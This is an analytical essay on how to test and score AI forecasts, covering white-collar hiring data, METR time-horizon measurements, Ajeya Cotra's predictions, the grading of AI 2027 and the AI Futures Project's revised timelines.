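The Burning Glass Institute published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* in November 2026 with RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI. Irwin and Brown (2026) summarise its findings in *1m+ missing jobs*. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had followed its 2005–2019 path. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to firms not hiring rather than to layoffs.

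A hiring slowdown is a plausible early sign of AI's effect on employment, because leaving a post empty is easier than dismissing someone. It would also be easy to miss in statistics on layoffs or unemployment. But the 1.5 million figure is itself based on an extrapolation. Actual employment is about 4.5% below the extrapolated path, and the whole gap would disappear if underlying growth had been about two thirds of a percentage point a year lower since 2019. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes.

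Their evidence on entry-level jobs is more specific. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements aimed at beginners was 3 to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. In the broader economy, it hardly changed. A general slowdown alone would not explain that difference, but the industries that use AI most include technology firms, which also hired unusually heavily during the pandemic, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of AI.

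The report's backers have a stake in its subject. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among the partners of RAISE US, which started with more than $500 million for education and training. AI companies benefit if people believe their products can do office work, and a retraining organisation is needed more if jobs are disappearing. That is a reason to check the baseline carefully, though the employment counts don't depend on who paid for the report.

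More recent figures, however, show job openings rising in some of the fields that seem most exposed to AI. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reports that American employers had 214,000 more openings in October than in September. Openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, so they fell by 56,000 in the rest of the economy. But the hiring rate stayed at 3.4%, and these figures cover only one month's change. The layoff rate was 1%, close to its historic low, which is hard to reconcile with mass replacement of workers but fits a slowdown in hiring.

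*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, July 2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people asked Anthropic's Claude to do. Real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7% lower in the occupations most exposed to AI than the comparison with other occupations would predict, but there was no detectable effect on employment. Edlich and Slok conclude that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down wages.

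Their design assumes that wages in the two groups would have moved in parallel without AI. That is doubtful for these years, because low-paid workers received unusually large raises during the pandemic labour shortage, and those raises later tapered off. The estimated loss was concentrated among the lowest-paid quarter of workers, while top earners showed no significant effect. The end of the shortage could explain this pattern at least as well as AI could. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* also warns that standard statistics can struggle to capture jobs that new technologies create. Analysts may therefore count the jobs AI removes more completely than the ones it adds.

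### Evidence against a delay

Weak aggregate effects are poor evidence that capability has stalled, but they are also not evidence that large effects are coming. If a forecaster explains every disappointing statistic by saying "it takes time", no result could show the forecast to be wrong.

A useful claim about delay names its cause, because each cause should leave different traces while people wait.

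| Cause of the delay | What should appear in the meantime | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Short, easily checked tasks move to AI first | Models do a task cheaply and dependably for years, but employers still pay people to do it |
| Reorganisation | New firms built around AI outperform older ones | The new firms need as many workers per dollar of sales as the older ones |
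| Bottleneck | Work speeds up at some steps and piles up before the slow one | Firms remove the slow step, but the whole process gets no faster |
| Uncounted investment | Firms spend heavily on training and new procedures, and early adopters improve first | Early adopters do no better than similar firms, even years after that spending ends |

The St. Louis Fed found that productivity has grown unusually fast in the information sector. Gains should appear there first if the need to reorganise causes the delay, since those firms already work with software and have less to change. If the gains faded while firms used AI more, or never spread to other industries with similar work, that would count against this explanation.

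The forecaster should also set a time limit on explaining missing gains by delay. Eight years passed between Solow's remark and the rise in American productivity growth, while electric motors took several decades to transform factories. A forecaster who relies on the first example should start to doubt the delay explanation in the early 2030s if widespread use of AI has still produced no measurable gain. The second example allows a longer wait for the full effect, but some early adopters should still pull ahead within a few years.

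Forecasts of long delays also need a test. If old, heavily regulated organisations such as hospitals and banks made large productivity gains within two or three years of adopting AI agents, that would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that adaptation takes decades. Rapid growth among software start-ups would be much weaker evidence, because they face few of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to slow adaptation.

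## Scoring forecasts made by extrapolation

A forecaster who extends a capability trend needs to set a date by which the forecast can be proved wrong, just as someone who explains missing effects by delay needs a date for giving up that explanation. Few forecasts about AI have reached such a date, and Sarma and colleagues count the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Several forecasts for 2025 and 2026 can now be checked, though some only roughly.

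### Writing a forecast that can fail

A forecast of the time horizon should include the success rate, the set of tasks, the date, a median and a range. Schrittwieser forecast in 2025 that models would work autonomously for eight hours by the middle of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon passed eight hours in February 2026 at a 50% success rate, but was about 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%. Schrittwieser did not specify a success rate, so supporters and critics can both claim to have been right.

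It also helps to write down the value you would get by extending the trend line. In January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) would be 169 at the end of the year. The top score was then 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so her forecast simply extended the trend. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 166, which is good evidence for the trend, but we can't infer much from it about Cotra's judgment.

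For yes-or-no questions, forecasters often use the Brier score, which is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. For a quantity such as the time horizon, each percentile can have its own penalty. If d is the distance between forecast and outcome, in doublings, the penalty for the percentile q is

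q × d if the outcome is higher, or (1 − q) × d if it is lower

For example, a forecaster receives a penalty of 0.2 if the outcome is one doubling above their 20th percentile and 0.8 if it is one doubling below, because outcomes should usually be above that percentile. Statisticians call both rules "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe.

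### When the test runs out

A saturated benchmark can make a precise forecast impossible to score. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) used the relation between general capability scores and time horizons in earlier models to forecast a 16-hour horizon for Claude Mythos Preview before METR had measured it. METR could then say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. It might have reported much the same result if the true horizon had been 30 hours, so the apparent match doesn't show that the forecast was accurate.

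METR's staff anticipated this problem. In an informal poll in late 2025, they were asked what the horizon would be at the end of 2026, on condition that METR still reported a comparable one. On average, they gave only about a 60% chance that the question would have a clear answer. Cotra's forecast had a similar weakness, since she described horizons at the top of her range as too long for METR to measure accurately.

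Barry points out in a March 2026 note for METR that analysis choices also matter more as METR runs out of long tasks. Forecasters can reduce disputes by agreeing in advance what to do if METR changes its tasks or publishes only a lower bound. Sarma and colleagues find that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, so any forecast further ahead than that should include such a rule.

### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

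On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by 31 December. Her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile 15 hours and her 80th about 40 hours. The record at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she set her median higher because growth might have sped up.

In February, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, wrote in March that her forecast already seemed much too conservative. She didn't take the 12 hours literally, because the interval around it was so wide, and gave more weight to the model's results on the longest tasks. Of 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time, including four reliably. She now guessed that agents would have a horizon of more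 than 100 hours by the end of the year, even if METR couldn't measure it.

The best current figure is METR's November result, which Faisal reports as about a working week for GPT-6 Astra. If we take that as 40 hours, the outcome falls at the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast. A well-calibrated forecaster should see an outcome at least that high about one time in five. Her January median was 0.7 doublings too low, and her later forecast of 100 hours was 1.3 doublings too high, so the January forecast was closer.

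That verdict is provisional. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach about 52 hours by the end of December, roughly midway between the two forecasts on a logarithmic scale. Her March guess was also about what agents could actually do, so a METR figure affected by the limits of its tasks would not settle whether the guess was right.

We can check whether Cotra's judgment improved on extrapolation by comparing her January forecast with two simple extrapolations. Both start from Opus 4.5's time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. One doubles every seven months, and the other every 135 days, the pace Greenblatt estimated for 2025 and published that August. Each has a range with the same relative width as Cotra's. The last column shows the total penalty across the three percentiles, taking 40 hours as the outcome.

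| Forecast for the end of 2026 | 20th percentile | Median | 80th percentile | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every seven months | 11 hours | 18 hours | 30 hours | 1.3 |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 15 hours | 24 hours | 40 hours | 0.7 |
| Doubling every 135 days | 24 hours | 38 hours | 63 hours | 0.3 |

Cotra's forecast did better than the long-run trend and worse than the recent one, because she had moved in the right direction but not far enough. But this ranking depends heavily on the measurement. If GPT-6 Astra's true horizon were 20 hours, the seven-month line would score best and the 135-day line worst. An error that large is within the range ErnestScribbler found for the human task times.

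Not all her misses were narrow. She listed some tasks that she thought AI still wouldn't be able to do by the end of 2026, with about 80% confidence in each. One was writing, from scratch, a paper good enough for a leading journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. That prediction looks wrong after the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI released in October.

### The staff poll and the predicted slowdown

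Respondents to the staff poll gave, on average, a 68% chance that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours. Those figures imply a median of about 22 hours, close to Cotra's. The record at the time was 2 hours 42 minutes, so the staff expected the horizon to double about every four and a half months, much faster than the long-run pace.

A horizon of 40 hours makes both answers "yes", so the Brier scores are 0.10 for the first question and 0.50 for the second, an average of 0.30. Answering 50% to both would have scored 0.25. The staff worked on the measure and expected faster growth than the old trend, but on the second question they still gave less than a one-in-three chance to what METR later reported. These scores are too little evidence to call them poor forecasters, because both questions depend on the same outcome, and only 10 people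 answered one and 12 the other.

The February post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, and one path on its chart had the horizon doubling every seven months again by the end of 2026. METR's November estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time is evidence against that path but doesn't rule it out. If the estimate was fitted to models from a longer period, it would be slow to reflect a recent change. The horizon rose from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February to 40 hours in November, which implies a doubling time of about 5.2 months. Those two horizons come from different sets of tasks, so the comparison doesn't prove a slowdown. The prediction that growth would slow remains open until the end of 2027.

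The single logistic curve of Ge and colleagues did much worse, with an adjusted ceiling about three doublings below 40 hours. Uncertainty about the human task times can't explain a miss that large. They didn't assign a probability to the plateau, so that forecast can't be given a Brier score.

### Forecasts for 2025

Cotra had also registered forecasts in December 2024 for the end of 2025. She overestimated progress on every benchmark in the survey except FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, where the best score jumped from about 2% to 24% within about a week of her forecast.

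Her largest error was her forecast that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reach $17 billion. It reached $30.5 billion. She had multiplied the survey's figure for 2024, $4.5 billion, by a growth factor that seemed reasonable to her. A friend who looked into it thought the 2024 figure should have been about $6.4 billion. With that starting value, her growth factor would have given $24 billion, which reduces the error from a factor of 1.8 to 1.3. An error that looks like a bad estimate of growth can therefore come largely from a wrong starting value.

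In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might automate AI research and become superhuman by the end of 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored the scenario's first year. They calculated how fast each quantity had moved relative to the scenario and concluded that overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026 their estimate was about 75%. The scenario covers 33 months, so its final events would come in mid-2029 at 65% of the predicted pace, or around the end of 2028 at 75%.

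| Measure | AI 2027's prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems | 85% by mid-2025, from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| A valuation of $500 billion for an AI company | June 2025 | OpenAI, October 2025 |

The overall figure depends on how one averages. It is between 58% and 66% when the predictions are grouped by category, while the average over individual predictions is 75% and the median is 84%. The result for time horizons depends on which curve one scores. Time horizons grew only 66% as fast as the curve in the graph published with the scenario, but that graph contained an error. They grew 104% as fast as a central path from the group's model. The published curve is fairer to score, because a model with many possible paths will usually contain one that fits.

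The commenter in tdo's thread who doubted that any model would catch up with the published curve by the end of 2025 was right, but the seven-month doubling trend led to the same forecast, so this hardly supports doubting trends. Catching up required at least an eightfold rise from GPT-5's horizon, or three doublings, and the trend allowed for less than one in the time remaining.

### Biological anchors

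Cotra's best-known forecast comes from her 2020 "biological anchors" model, which estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI able to transform the economy, partly by comparison with the human brain. The model then extended trends in computing prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency to estimate when somebody could afford the training run. Its median was around 2050, and in 2022 Cotra moved her own median to about 2040.

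Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, argues on his blog Astral Codex Ten that the model was mostly sound but assumed much too little algorithmic progress. The model had the compute requirement halving roughly every two to three years. Halving every two and a half years raises efficiency fourfold in five years, while the threefold yearly growth that forecasters now often use raises it 243-fold. The two differ by a factor of about 60, equal to nearly three years of growth in training compute at the recent rate, and the gap keeps widening because the error is in a growth rate.

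A reader of the blog suspects that social pressure influenced Cotra's result. If her estimate of algorithmic progress had been higher, the reader argues, she might have changed other assumptions to keep the date respectable. Her later revisions moved in the same direction as opinion around her, and she attributed them largely to further thought and discussion rather than new events. Alexander replies that only one study of algorithmic progress existed when she wrote. She rounded its figure down, but rounding it up would still have given a date he considers far too late.

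A forecaster can score the inputs to the forecast, and the assumption about algorithms was testable within a few years. Nobody can score the date itself yet, because "too late" here means later than people now expect, and those expectations can also be wrong. Outsiders can't settle a dispute about motives either. Long forecasts become much more useful when their makers publish intermediate predictions like the one about algorithms.

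### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, regularly updates its forecast dates for AI milestones. In the scenario, AI took over all coding in early 2027. By the start of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland both had median forecasts well after that, which they have since moved earlier. An "automated coder" is an AI so good that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" is a harder milestone, reached when the company would prefer AI alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

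| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 |

In November, both forecasters gave an earlier date for the harder milestone than they had given in April for the easier one.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change partly to faster growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from five and a half months to four. He also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That second change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new pace. Measurements of the trend cannot check it, because it is a judgment about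 how long a horizon an automated coder needs.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They switched to estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers, and their forecast dates moved only slightly earlier.

The largest change came after METR's assessment of Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Kokotajlo's August forecast was the most aggressive in the group, but even his model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. Most of the update's simpler extrapolations now put the arrival of the superhuman researcher in the second half of 2027, while one based on employees' estimates of their own productivity gave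 mid-2028.

When an event with a probability below 4% under a model happens, it is strong evidence against that model. But the outcome here is itself an estimate, and if the true speed-up is at the low end of METR's range, it never reached the threshold of 1.7. A better test is whether the speed-up persists and whether other developers report one.

Good forecasters may revise their forecasts often, but the direction of each revision should be hard to predict. If forecasters can tell that they will probably move their date earlier next year, they should move it now. The AI Futures Project has moved its dates both earlier and later since 2025. Expert surveys look worse on this test. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys a year apart, and that forecasts made by other methods have mostly moved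 earlier too. This suggests that forecasters reacted too slowly to earlier evidence.

The November forecast will also be hard to score, because no company is likely to dismiss all its researchers to test which arrangement it prefers, and because the forecasters exclude a world in which companies deliberately slow down. Sarma and colleagues propose markers that are easier to observe, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own. At METR's latest pace, AI would reach a 50% horizon of two working weeks in early March 2027.

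### Who was closer, by type of question

Forecasters who expected benchmark trends to accelerate in 2025 mostly guessed too high. Respondents to one survey of forecasters expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the best score was 81%. Greenblatt had seen good arguments that time horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, and lowered his expectations when GPT-5 reached about two hours. For 2026, Cotra and METR's staff guessed too low, and people who predicted a plateau were much further off. Extrapolating the recent growth rate would have been more accurate than predicting either an acceleration or a plateau.

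Forecasts of real-world use were sometimes too low and sometimes too high. Revenue grew faster than most forecasters expected, and the same survey's respondents underestimated the total for leading AI companies by about half. But OpenAI missed its own target of a billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025. AI 2027 correctly predicted that personal-assistant agents would struggle to gain widespread use that year, while more specialised coding agents caught on. The same forecast about "adoption" can therefore be right when scored by revenue and wrong when scored by user counts, or the reverse.

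Doubters have been more accurate about economic effects so far. Hinton's prediction about radiologists failed, and most executives surveyed still report no effect on employment or productivity. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that the world in 2027 will look much like the world in 2025. That prediction is still open, and scoring it will require deciding what "much like" means. If productivity in white-collar industries keeps rising, the two sides could easily disagree about the result.

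Many sceptical claims have no date. One reader of Astral Codex Ten quotes Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the industry, as writing that language models "are not going to magically sprout new capabilities". The models' later progress contradicts this on any ordinary reading, but nobody can formally score a claim that names no capability or deadline. Zitron also warns about the industry's finances, but a correct forecast of a crash would not make him right about the models. The Argument reviewed AI predictions for 2025 more generally and found that those based on liking or disliking the technology did very badly.

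### Selection

The record of extrapolation looks better than it should because people remember the trends that lasted. In the same discussion on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander defends trend forecasting by pointing to Moore's law, American economic growth and the spread of solar panels, which are all famous because they continued. Processor clock speeds also rose steadily for decades, but that trend ended and few people now cite it. Even Farmer and Lafond's tests left out technologies that had not improved. A fairer test would use trends that people were extrapolating at some past date, before anyone knew which would continue.

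Counting correct answers also favours extrapolators. Another reader in that discussion observes that forecasts of a trend's end have a worse record than forecasts that it will continue, although every trend eventually ends. Suppose a trend runs for nineteen years and breaks in the twentieth. Someone who predicts every year that it will continue is right nineteen times, and someone who predicts a break every year is right once, though neither knew when the break would come. Someone who gave a 5% chance of a break each year would get an average Brier score of 0.0475, hardly better than the 0.05 for someone who was always certain the trend would continue. Yet the difference between a 5% risk and no risk would have mattered a great deal to a company that built a factory in the nineteenth year.

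The people who publish numbers are a selected group too. Cotra and the AI Futures Project published their forecasts and graded them in public, so their mistakes are easy to list. Fewer sceptics have done this, so there is less evidence of how well sceptics forecast. One reader of Cotra's January post offered to bet up to $10,000 against short AI timelines, but the two sides would still have to agree on a measure and a date before anyone could win.
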